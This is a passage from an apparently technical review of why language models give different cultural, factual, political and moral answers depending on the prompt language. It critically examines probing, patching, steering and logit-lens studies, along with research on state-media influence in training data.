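| Persona prompt | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.411 | 86.0 |
| Steering vector | 0.504 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 33.3 |
| Preference tuning | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.462 | 32.7 |

All three methods brought the answers closer to the target, and the persona prompt did best. The test included only about 25 people or places per language, and none of the changes in Spanish was statistically significant. In the scenarios, only the persona prompt had much effect. This isn't surprising, because only that prompt told the model which country the scenario was set in. Without that information, the recycling bin is a reasonable answer to a question in English.

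Steering had the largest side effects on other questions. On ordinary facts, it changed the mix of answers about five times as much as the persona prompt did. It also required a search through 48 layers and 15 strengths for each case. For German, the best layer was 24, 40 or 45, depending on which pairs of answers Manev used to build the vector, so the experiment doesn't identify one place in the network where the model chooses between right answers.

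Manev concludes that inconsistency between languages is at least partly a problem of how the model selects among answers it has already learned. A persona prompt contains no information about Spassky's passports, so if it makes the model name France more often, the model must already have learned that France was a possible answer and previously selected another. In a further experiment that supports this conclusion, preference tuning on the everyday scenarios alone, without any of the test facts, also moved the factual answers towards the target in all three languages.

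The persona prompt reduced the distance by only 12 to 24%. Some of the remainder is probably sampling noise, and some may come from facts that the model recalls less well in one of the languages. Assigning a persona is also different from changing the language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the two using advice on personal relationships in 12 languages. It examined features such as tentativeness and emotional expression, and found that the effects varied considerably between models. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models behaved differently when asked directly about gender patterns than when they generated media content. This difference appeared smaller when prompts named the country in English than when they were in the local language.

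### Too little variation and too much

In these results, models often fail to adapt to the prompt language when users would want a local answer, yet their answers vary between languages when users would want the same one. Both problems could occur if the prompt language influenced answers equally strongly for every question.

As an invented example, suppose that asking in Japanese adds one point to the score of the answer more common in Japanese text, and that naming Japan adds five. For the pumpkin, "orange" starts three points ahead of "green". For the citizenship of a person with two passports, the two answers start level. Softmax then gives the answer favoured in Japanese these probabilities:

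| Question | No cue (%) | Asked in Japanese (%) | Japan named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a pumpkin | 5 | 12 | 88 |
| Citizenship | 50 | 73 | 99 |

The language cue barely affects the answer about the pumpkin's color, because "orange" has a large lead, but it shifts the citizenship answer by 23 points. At temperature zero, the model would answer "orange" in both languages, while even a tiny cue would determine its citizenship answer. This would also explain why naming a country closes most of the gap that Veselovsky and colleagues measured.

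If this is roughly right, strengthening the language cue for every question would produce more green pumpkins and make citizenship answers differ more across languages. Training a model to give the same answers in every language would have the opposite effect. To avoid both problems, the strength of the cue would have to depend on the question. This explanation is untested because Veselovsky and colleagues and Manev used different models and questions. The explanation would fit equally well whether the extra point came from the middle layers or the final ones.

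## Where in the network is a culturally specific answer settled?

In Veselovsky and colleagues' patching experiment, Gemma 2 9B seemed to choose between cultures well before its last layers, but it only had to answer with a digit or a letter. A model also has to find and spell out a name when it writes an answer such as "Ilmarinen", the smith god of Finnish mythology.

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, argue that models usually fail at the last stage, the readout, which turns internal states into words. In their account, the internal states distinguish between cultures, but the readout favours names from dominant traditions such as the Greek and Roman. If so, the final layers would strongly affect cultural content.

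### Naming 270 mythological figures

The study takes 27 roles, such as the sun god, the household spirit and death personified, from Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a catalogue of recurring themes in traditional stories. For each role, the researchers chose a figure from each of ten mythologies: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. Of the 270 pairs of role and culture, they left four out of the scoring because the tradition has no such figure. Japanese mythology, for example, has no flood survivor.

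The study covered 18 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models. The free-answer test used five English wordings of the question for each name, and a pair counted as correct if at least three of the five answers gave the right name.

For the linear probe, the models were given sentences such as "Ilmarinen embodies the role of the smith of the gods", which don't mention the culture. The researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal states at the name to predict which of the ten cultures it came from, and report its accuracy at the best layer. To control for the task's format, they also gave the models multiple-choice questions whose options were the ten names for one role. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on both the questions and the probe.

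| Test | Average over 18 models (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the culture | 79 | 61–88 |
| Model picks the name from ten options | 67 | 20–96 |
| Model gives the name freely | 26 | 9–43 |

Multiple choice recovers most of what the probe finds, so Chelombitko and colleagues conclude from these averages that the model loses the other 41 points when it generates the name. Their clearest example is Phi-4, which scored 86% on the probe, 86% on multiple choice and 31% on free answers. Larger models named more figures, but the gap between probe and free answers remained in every model family. Among the Llama models, it fell from 70 points at 1.2 billion parameters to 63 at 8 billion.

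### Recognising a name and recalling it

The probe and the multiple-choice questions both supply the name, while the free answer requires the model to recall it. A person may recognise Ilmarinen as Finnish but fail to think of him when asked for the Finnish smith god, and the same could be true of a model. The control for format therefore doesn't remove the most important difference between the tasks, which is whether they require recall.

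The probe also uses states from the model's run on the sentence about Ilmarinen, not from its run on the question about the smith god, which it gets wrong. The probe therefore can't show that the right name, or anything leading to it, was present when the model answered wrongly. The question mentions Finnish mythology, so telling cultures apart is not the hard part of answering it.

The name comes before the role in the sentence, so the states at the name contain nothing about the role. The probe can therefore test only whether a model recognises the culture of a name, and even then it partly measures spelling. A simple program that saw only short letter sequences identified the culture of 60% of the names, and the probe scored about 50% on the states before the first layer. At the best layer, the probe averaged 79%, 19 points above the spelling program, and the difference was statistically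 significant in 17 of the 18 models. The models do seem to recognise many of the names, but much of the 79% can be reached without their layers.

Five models scored higher on multiple choice than the probe did on their internal states, with a difference of 27 points for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. So the three scores also can't be treated as successive steps that can only lose information.

The researchers then sorted the pairs by whether the probe and the free answer were right. In every model, the largest group was pairs where the probe was right and the free answer was wrong. These pairs, whose answers Chelombitko and colleagues call suppressed at decoding, made up 65% of the total on average. In another 18%, both were wrong. Together, these figures imply that 83% of the free answers were wrong, more than the 74% in the table, perhaps because the paper uses more than one round of scoring.

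A test that usually succeeds and one that usually fails will produce a large group of this kind whatever the cause. If the two results had nothing to do with each other, its expected share would be:

$$0.79\times 0.83\approx 0.66$$

That is almost exactly the reported 65%, so on average the probe's success with a name hardly predicts whether the model can produce it. The size of the group therefore adds no evidence that the name was represented inside the model and then lost before the output.

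Some free answers marked wrong may be correct. For the magic weapon of Norse mythology, the answer list gives only Gram, the sword of the hero Sigurd, although Thor's hammer is a magic weapon too. A model that named the hammer would be marked wrong in the free-answer test, but multiple choice avoids this problem because each culture has only one option. The study describes the typical wrong answers as refusals, hedges and plausible figures from the right tradition, which is what ambiguous questions would produce.

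The models also did best on roles that popular reference works associate with a single name, and almost never found the expected figure for roles such as "repeated transformation". Weak recall and ambiguous questions explain this at least as well as a faulty readout does.

### Late readings and late patches

Results from two of the instruments do suggest that the answer is settled near the end of the network. The researchers used the logit lens to find the depth at which the first token of the right name ranked first for at least 5% of the pairs. Every model reached this point in the last 12% of its layers, at a median depth of 96%. Greek and Roman names crossed a similar threshold first, and the other names crossed it about 1.3 layers later in a 32-layer model.

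In the Ottawa case, the right answer ranked first in the middle layers but fell below a wrong one later. If the readout suppressed names that a model had already found, the same pattern should appear here. But the right names emerge only near the end, and in most models they rank first for less than a quarter of the pairs at every layer. The lens can miss information, so this doesn't rule out suppression, but it provides no evidence for it. Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge that the lens isn't calibrated for the middle layers. They use it only to argue that models represent cultures before they produce names, and they use patching for causal evidence.

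In the patching experiment, the researchers copied the internal state from a question about one culture into the same question about another, then checked which of the two correct names scored higher. The copied culture's name won most often at a median depth of 89%. At that peak, it won 75% of comparisons in the median model, and the median gain over the unpatched runs was 55 points. Each model had only 20 comparisons, from five roles and four pairs of cultures, and the researchers patched every fourth layer. For Qwen-3.6-27B, they had to estimate the result from lens readings because the model's predicted first word under the usual prompt was always "Here".

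A late patch would have this effect wherever in the network the model had computed the name, because the copied state may already contain the finished answer. In six of the 18 models, the effect peaked at the very last layer. After that layer, only the conversion into scores remains, so the patched run must produce the same scores as the run that supplied the state. A strong effect there shows that the two questions have different answers, but it doesn't show where the model computed them.

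The effect of patching stayed near its starting level through the first third of the network and rose through the middle layers. Some of the information that distinguishes a Greek answer from a Finnish one is therefore present well before the final layers.

### Do Greek and Roman names replace the others?

When all five wordings of a question got a wrong answer, the answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues take this to mean that the models explore instead of settling on one substitute. This low agreement fits poorly with their claim that the readout collapses onto dominant traditions, because if "Zeus" kept replacing the name of a Finnish god, the same wrong answer should recur across the wordings.

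The paper's best evidence for a collapse comes from multiple choice. When models missed a Roman figure, they picked the Greek one for the same role 49% of the time, compared with 11% if the errors had been spread evenly. But five of the 27 roles have the same name in both traditions on the answer list: Apollo, Deucalion, Prometheus, Orpheus and Semele. If both copies stayed among the options, a model could only guess between them. On average, the models missed about 11 of the 27 Roman figures and chose the Greek one for about five of those. Guessing between identical names would then explain two or three of the five.

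Accuracy doesn't follow a culture's dominance either. Multiple-choice accuracy was highest for Japanese figures, at 78%, and barely higher for Roman figures (59%) than for Finnish ones (58%).

### Asking in a second language

All the results so far come from English questions whose answers are names in the Latin alphabet, so the models didn't have to convert anything into another language. Even if a fault at readout were proven, it would therefore differ from the conversion step in statement (b), and it wouldn't be evidence that the final layers treat prompt languages differently.

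To test the effect of prompt language, the researchers also asked about each tradition in a living language associated with it, such as Italian for Roman mythology and Arabic for Egyptian. Mesopotamian mythology has no such language, so they used differently worded English questions as a control. Models did slightly better in English overall. The paper reports averages of 23% and 19%, but its table of all 18 models implies 26% and 20%.

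English questions had a 24-point advantage for Greek figures and an 18-point advantage for Egyptian ones, while Chinese and Finnish questions beat English ones by 7 and 6 points. Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that each tradition does best in the language that documents it most fully. However, the Mesopotamian control, which compared two English wordings, also produced a 4-point difference, so the Chinese and Finnish advantages are barely larger than the effect of rewording. For seven of the languages, a language model helped translate the prompts and no native speaker checked them.

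The main result is that two wordings in the same language tended to succeed on the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.57. The correlation between an English wording and one in the other language was only 0.29. A model can often name a figure in one language but not in the other, much as GPT-5 could give some of the facts in ECLeKTic in only one language.

Chelombitko and colleagues' test uses only the model's answers, so it can't locate the difference between prompt languages in the network. They conclude that the readout depends on the prompt language, but the prompt language affects every layer from the first one on. The answers would show the same correlations if a Hindi description led the model to the stored name less reliably than an English one.

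The researchers respond in several ways to the objection that models may read some of the languages badly. Tiny Aya, a small model trained on many languages, did almost equally well in English and in the other languages. Leaving out the models with little multilingual training barely changed the order of the cultures. They also argue that poor reading can't explain the correlations, because a model that can't read Finnish would fail all five Finnish wordings together, which would raise the correlation within that language.

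That last argument weakens their case, because such a model would also succeed on English questions that it fails in Finnish, which would lower the correlation between languages and widen the gap they present as evidence. The gap was in fact largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.44) and among the smallest in Tiny Aya (0.19). But poor reading is probably not the whole explanation, since OLMo-3.1-32B, trained mainly on English, also had a small gap (0.21).

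If a pair counts as solved when the model passes in either language, the average rises from 26% to 34%. Part of that gain comes from asking ten questions instead of five, so the researchers tested 12 of the models with ten English wordings as a control. These models solved 28% of pairs with five wordings in each language and 23% with ten in English. When at least six of the ten answers had to be right, they did better with English alone, solving 17% compared with 13%. The prompt language therefore changes which names a model can produce. But the gain is hard to use, because a user who doesn't know the name would still have to choose between two answers.

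### The longest river in Japan

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, found a case in which later layers seem to make an answer more local. They wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as its highest mountain, and put them to models with different training:

- Llama 2 13B, trained mostly on English.
- Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training mainly on Japanese.
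- LLM-jp-3, trained from scratch on similar amounts of English and Japanese.

Researchers first asked a model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and saved both answers. They then replaced the country's name with "our country", asked again in Japanese, and used the logit lens to track the probability of each saved answer across the model's layers.

On the question about Japan's longest river, the middle layers of Llama 2, an English-centred model, leaned towards the Mississippi. Later layers shifted towards a Japanese answer, but not enough for the final answer to suit a Japanese user. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 leaned first towards English, then towards Japanese, and finally answered with the Japanese word for English. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 settled on Japanese much earlier in the network. Averaged over the questions,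 Llama 2 favoured the American answer through most of its middle layers and switched to the Japanese one only near the end. It showed a similar early preference for American answers in Chinese, French and Arabic.

These readings suggest that the final layers of an English-centred model partly correct a cultural bias from the middle layers, whereas according to the mythology study, the end of the network causes one. Training on Japanese seems to make the correction unnecessary, but only for Japanese prompts. When Zhong and colleagues asked about "our country" in English, all three models favoured the American answer.

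However, their measure mixes language with culture. It compares an American answer in English with a Japanese answer in Japanese. "Mississippi" written in Japanese would count towards neither, nor would the name of a Japanese river written in English. Llama 2's actual answer about the official language, the Japanese word for English, also counts towards neither. The Japanese answer would show the same late rise even if the model had settled on a Japanese river in the middle layers, in a form that resembled English, and then merely converted the name. Separating a change of country from a change of language would require following both countries' answers in both languages.

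That objection applies less to the two single cases, where the lens showed American content directly. But no intervention tested whether later layers used that content.

### Overlapping cultures inside the model

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, look for cultural bias in the representation itself. Their method, CultureScope, saves a model's internal state for an answer about, say, holidays in Greece. It then pastes the state into a second prompt that asks the same model to list the cultural knowledge the state contains. Comparing the lists for different countries gives a "flattening score", the share of one country's knowledge that also turns up for another:

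$$F(t\to s)=\sum_{k\notin U}\sigma_t(k)\,\mathbf{1}[k\in K_s]$$

Here $\sigma_t(k)$ is the weight of item $k$ for country $t$, and the weights add up to 1. $K_s$ is the list for country $s$, and $U$ contains the items that appear for every country. Suppose the items for Greece are olive oil (0.5), name days (0.3) and feta (0.2). If only olive oil also appears for Spain, the score from Greece to Spain is 0.5.

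In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Western and other well-documented cultures had high scores. Less documented cultures seemed less affected, probably because the models had little information about them. Some of the overlap is accurate, since Spaniards also cook with olive oil. Countries with longer lists will also match more items, so the score partly reflects how much the model can generate about each country.

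Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that a model's representations of different cultures may overlap and that cultural information may also be lost at readout. They point out that the studies used different material, since everyday customs rarely have a single right answer. But their probe doesn't show that the cultures are separate when a model answers a question, so it gives little reason to favor readout over overlap as the source of the bias.

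Yu and colleagues rewrote their study, replacing CultureScope with CulTrace, a method that gives more direct evidence of the order in which information appears in the network. They trained a decoder for each layer to describe the contents of that layer's internal state in words. The models answered English questions about everyday topics such as food, sport and family in ten countries. In the decoders' descriptions, the topic of the question appeared first, then the culture and then the answer. A broader region (such as North Africa for Algeria) or a wrong culture often appeared before the right one.

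The table shows the average layer at which the right culture first appeared, for six of the countries:

| Country | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| United States | 13.2 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Spain | 13.9 | 18.7 | 18.4 |
| Iran | 16.5 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a model confuses cultures while narrowing down the right one, not at the output, and that corrections may work best in the middle layers.

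Some of the confusion may come from the decoders. Ministral's most common wrong reading was "Inuit" for nine of the ten countries, including Spain and the United States. Gemma's frequent wrong readings included "Maasai" for every country. Yu and colleagues describe Japan and the United States as default cultures of Llama and Gemma, but a decoder might also output a culture when the state it reads doesn't clearly encode one. The early wrong readings are therefore weak evidence about the models.

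The later appearance of Algeria and Azerbaijan in the layers is harder to dismiss, because the order of the countries is much the same in all three models. But the decoders identified Algeria in at most 7% of readings across the layers, so its average may come from a minority of the questions. The decoders may also recognise Algeria less readily than China.

### Which layers settle the answer?

The best causal evidence on where a model chooses a culture still comes from Gemma 2 9B, where patching and steering worked between about layers 19 and 30 of 42, or 45% to 70% of the way through the network. CulTrace's readings show the right culture first appearing in much the same range, about 40% to 50% of the way through for China and 70% to 75% for Algeria. The interventions and the readings therefore both place the choice mainly in the middle of the network, at least for models with 4 to 9 billion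 parameters.

It is harder to tell where the model chooses a particular name or custom. This seems to happen after it chooses the culture, since CulTrace finds answers in later layers than cultures and the lens shows mythological names only near the end of the network. But the model may have selected a name several layers before the lens shows it. If models identify less documented cultures later, they have fewer layers left to recall a name, which could contribute to their poor results on such cultures, though nobody has tested this.

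None of these experiments shows the final layers replacing a right cultural answer with a wrong one. A more direct test would start with a cultural figure that a model can name when asked in Finnish but not in English. The researcher would copy the state from the failed English run into the successful Finnish run, one layer at a time, and use states from unrelated English questions as a control. If the model still gave the right name after receiving the failed run's state at layer 20, but not after receiving an unrelated one, the failed run would have contained the necessary information at that layer, and the error would have come later. If the model failed with both states, the error would more likely have come from the earlier layers.

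## Do political and moral framings change with the language of the prompt?

Many political and moral questions have no accepted answer that a test can check, unlike the name of the Finnish smith god. A model can give two users similar facts but leave them with different opinions. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) studied a case that involves both facts and opinions. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, how many people particular airstrikes had killed, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish-Kurdish conflict.

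The estimates were 27% lower (±11 points) in the attacker's language. According to Swissinfo, when the question was in the language of the attacked group, the model also tended to report more women and children killed and to describe the strikes as indiscriminate. In the attacker's language, it was more likely to deny that a strike had happened.

In an invented example, the Hebrew answer is "The strike killed 11 people" and the Arabic answer is "The indiscriminate strike killed 15 people, including four children".

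| Kind of difference | Hebrew answer | Arabic answer | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 11 dead | 15 dead | No |
| Selection | Children not mentioned | Four children mentioned | Yes |
| Tone | "strike" | "indiscriminate strike" | Depends on a judgement |

If the number in the Hebrew answer were corrected, the answers would still differ in what they include and in tone. The methods for factual answers can handle only the number, because it has a correct value. The lower figures in Hebrew are hard to explain as a failure to express a known fact, since a model needs no special vocabulary to write 15 instead of 11.

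The country a model names as the owner of a disputed territory can also change with the language of the prompt. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) tested multilingual models on such disputes and found that they recalled information differently depending on the language.

### Answers about governments

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of political framing. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and English about political leaders, institutions and systems. They then put both answers to each question into the same language, and nine research assistants compared them. On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer about half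 the time, so Chinese-prompted answers were not more favourable in general.

A language model judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. If the slant came from clumsy conversion into Chinese, it should shrink in larger models, which seem to convert concepts into words more reliably. But these percentages measure only how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight difference in tone that appeared in every pair would score 100%.

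Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's media, the more often a model's answers in the local language favoured those in power, compared with its answers in English. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourability for newer models in 38 countries.

These countries differ in more than press freedom. Turkmen and Tajik, for example, probably supply little training text, and models may express criticism less well in them. But the countries with the freest media showed no tilt towards the government as a group, even though they include Estonia, whose language is also small. Scarce training text alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

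### Moral verdicts

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example in which a model's verdict changes with the language. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the ultimatum in English but supported the parents in Chinese.

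The researchers tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and on 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The models were more lenient than the forum's users, blaming the narrator in an average of 39.6% of the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 53.6% for the users. Most models became even more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese, a statistically significant shift (p = 0.020).

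Li and colleagues link the paternity-test verdicts to a change of priorities, from equality in English to loyalty in Chinese. But if the parents told the story, a general tendency in Chinese to side with the narrator would produce the same reversal. The researchers also ran each dilemma only once per condition, at temperature zero, where a tiny change in the scores can reverse a close verdict.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found signs that a Chinese prompt makes a model reason more like a Chinese speaker. OpenAI's GPT put more weight on relationships with others and on context when answering in Chinese, while its English answers were more individualistic and analytic. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute how robust these tendencies are.

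*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 open models with those of humans in six languages. The models' verdicts varied considerably by language, but they generally matched human judgements best in English, even when those judgements came from Chinese sources. A change of verdict is therefore not good evidence that a model has adopted the values of the language's speakers.

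### When political opinions barely change

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found almost no differences in models' political opinions between English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They asked models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which help people find a party that shares their views. They varied the prompt wording to test whether a model's opinions were stable, and sampled 30 answers per wording.

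Only 6 of the 15 models passed at least half of these stability tests. For those six, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the overall left-right position did not differ significantly between English and any other language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Differences between models were much larger than differences between languages.

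Other studies report more variation. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned furthest towards the libertarian left in English, and that their answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were often more centrist or right-leaning. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, describe systematic differences across 33 languages. However, their basic score measures how strongly a model agrees or disagrees with a statement, so a general tendency to agree in one language could also shift the averages. *Multilingual Political Views* also mentions translation differences as a possible cause.

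Weeber and colleagues found almost no differences, which is compatible with the findings on state media. Opinions about taxes or the environment appear in text from many countries, and a model can learn them from English. But much of the Turkmen text about Turkmenistan's government in a model's training data may come from media which that government controls. Weeber and colleagues expect answers in languages with less training text to differ little from those in English, while Waight and colleagues expect the influence of a country's institutions to be strongest in such languages. Both could be right if the first expectation holds for general opinions and the second for subjects that a country's own media dominate.

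### Source texts, preference training and rules

Waight and colleagues traced part of the slant to specific texts. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models, for passages that overlapped with articles scripted by the Chinese government or distributed through an official app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

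They then trained Llama 2 13B further on government-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. The model called China a democratic country after training on 64,000 scripted articles, but still called it an autocracy after training on the same number of ordinary Chinese web pages.

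This experiment shows that source texts can cause such a slant, but it probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, and they acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment.

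The slant spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and less to Korean. It also affected English answers. If the training had changed only a concept of the Chinese government shared across languages, the effect should not have depended so much on token overlap. Some of the slant therefore seems tied to the tokens themselves. This link could matter in the early layers that read the tokens or in the late layers that produce them.

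Preference training is a second possible cause. Companies may do it mostly in English, so a slant could persist in languages that the training covered less well. Weeber and colleagues' second experiment is evidence against this, at least for Western languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 3B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers based on English party manifestos, once towards the left and once towards the right. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages.

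A model's answers can change while its underlying slant remains. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that preference training leaves partisan structure intact inside a model. The model's internal states sat slightly to one side of a partisan axis even though the text expressed no political stance. If training hides a slant better in some languages than in others, changing the prompt language could reveal it. The study doesn't test this because it derived its axis from posts by members of the US Congress.

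Developers can also restrict what a model says about sensitive subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. Both models refused most often in Arabic, so the prompt language also had an effect, though a less obvious one. Some of these refusals happened only because the model didn't know the person.

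Models can also restrict content in subtler ways than refusing to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) submitted 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek and got an error or an empty response for only 12. On other topics, the model's visible reasoning and its final answer diverged, most clearly when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people. This suppression appears late in the generated text, which is different from suppression in the network's final layers.

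Comparing two companies' models helps to separate the effects of source texts from those of developers' choices. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found Chinese propaganda in only 1 of 1,200 English answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 2 of 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Both models produced more propaganda in Chinese, with DeepSeek-R1 producing about 1.5 times as much as o3-mini-high. OpenAI has no obvious reason to favour Beijing in Chinese, so its model's answers probably reflect source texts. DeepSeek's larger share could come from its rules or its choice of training data. According to Messing, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro is strongly favourable to China in both languages, so comparing languages would miss much of its slant.

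These causes should leave different traces inside a model. The table gives predictions, not findings:

| Cause | Likely trace inside the model |
|---|---|
| Source texts that teach different associations | The states for a subject, such as a political leader, already differ between prompt languages in the middle layers |
| Source texts that teach stock phrases | The middle-layer states are similar, but late features raise the scores of the phrase's tokens in one language |
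| Preference training that works better in some languages | The slant is present in every language, but the signal that restrains it is weaker in some |
| Rules on sensitive subjects | A signal for the subject leads to a refusal or a standard answer, often from the first token and in several languages |

Only stock phrases would clearly produce the late, answer-specific effect that statement (c) requires. Models could plausibly reproduce such phrases, since Waight and colleagues found that commercial models could complete 3% to almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. But a model could recall such a phrase in its middle layers instead.

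### Do the final layers add the framing?

Research on political content inside models mostly suggests that it is strongest in the middle layers. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) reports that these layers carried the strongest ideological signals in the 7-billion-parameter models it studied, while very late layers mainly affected fluency. Its steering experiments therefore used only layers 8 to 24 and didn't test whether intervening near the output would also change the model's stance.

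*The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) measured partisanship at every layer of a model with two probes, one on the full internal state and one on only 64 active features from a sparse autoencoder. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second probe's score rose from 0.53 at the start to 0.944 at the final layer, but it was lower than the first probe's in the middle layers. Partisanship was therefore already present in the middle layers, spread over many directions, and later layers concentrated it into fewer features. This made it easier to detect but doesn't show that the late layers created the slant.

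Studies of social stereotypes more often link them to the final layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work that located bias neurons mainly in the final layers, and also in the first layers of some models. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the attention components linked to gender bias were generally in the last four layers. However, a component that helps produce a stereotyped word is likely to be near the output even if the stereotype arose elsewhere.

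None of these findings shows that the final layers treat prompt languages differently. Nadeem and colleagues come closer, arguing that the directions for political ideology don't match across languages. Before steering Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, they rotate the internal states for other languages to line up with English. If the directions differ in the middle layers, some differences in framing could arise well before the conversion step. Weeber and colleagues' results suggest more sharing across languages, but they studied only Western languages, while Nadeem and colleagues' steering data included Urdu and Punjabi. Neither group isolated the effect of the final layers.

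*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) still described it as unclear whether, across languages, the layers where researchers can read stereotype information are also the ones that affect the output. Li and colleagues suggest that late language transitions could help explain the moral verdicts in their study, but the evidence they cite is Wang and colleagues' study of short factual answers. The claim that final layers change political and moral framings therefore extrapolates from factual questions like the one about Canada's capital.

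The extrapolation is difficult to test because a framing can consist of many small choices. In an invented example, an answer contains 20 points where a model could use either a neutral or a favourable expression. The two are equally likely in English, but in Chinese the final layers add 0.4 to the favourable expression's score, which raises its probability from 50% to 60%. If the choices are independent, the Chinese answer will contain more favourable expressions than the English one in about 74% of comparisons, counting ties as half. That is close to the 75.3% that Waight and colleagues measured, even though the slant could not be detected from any single word.

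In a real answer, earlier choices also affect later ones. Once a model has written "indiscriminate", every layer processes that word when computing the next one, so a difference that began in the final layers then appears in the middle layers too. The two answers also stop lining up word for word, which leaves no obvious pair of positions for activation patching. Researchers could avoid both problems by supplying the same opening in each language and measuring only the choice between "strike" and "indiscriminate strike". This would show which layers determine that one choice, but which facts the answer includes could still depend on other layers.

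## Does the language of the question, the reasoning or the answer make the difference?

When Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA2-7B in Chinese for Canada's capital, the model had to both read and write Chinese. If they had asked in Chinese but requested the answer in English, a correct "Ottawa" would have pointed to a problem with writing Chinese, and "Toronto" to a problem with reading the question or recalling the fact. Most studies change both languages together, so their results don't show which of these problems caused an error. The mythology study, in which failures correlated more strongly within a language than between languages, has the same limitation.

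### Four combinations instead of two

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Hindi. The explanations predict different results once the languages of question and answer vary separately:

| Explanation | English question, English answer (%) | English question, Hindi answer (%) | Hindi question, English answer (%) | Hindi question, Hindi answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
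| The model loses answers when it writes Hindi | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| The model reads Hindi, or recalls facts from it, less well | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Both, equally | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

An ordinary study measures only the outer two columns, which are the same in every row. With all four, the effects of the two languages can be calculated separately. If $Y_{q,a}$ is the accuracy for question language $q$ and answer language $a$, with E for English and H for Hindi, then:

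$$\text{question effect}=\frac{(Y_{EE}-Y_{HE})+(Y_{EH}-Y_{HH})}{2},\qquad \text{answer effect}=\frac{(Y_{EE}-Y_{EH})+(Y_{HE}-Y_{HH})}{2}$$

The three rows give question effects of 0, 20 and 10 points and answer effects of 20, 0 and 10.

If the answer effect is close to zero, conversion into Hindi can't explain the gap. A large answer effect is weaker evidence that the final layers cause the gap, because every layer processes the request to answer in Hindi. Fierro and colleagues found that the output language was already represented at the last token when their models extracted the fact. Changing late layers to force the output language would test their role more specifically, but this can damage the text.

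### Thirty-six combinations

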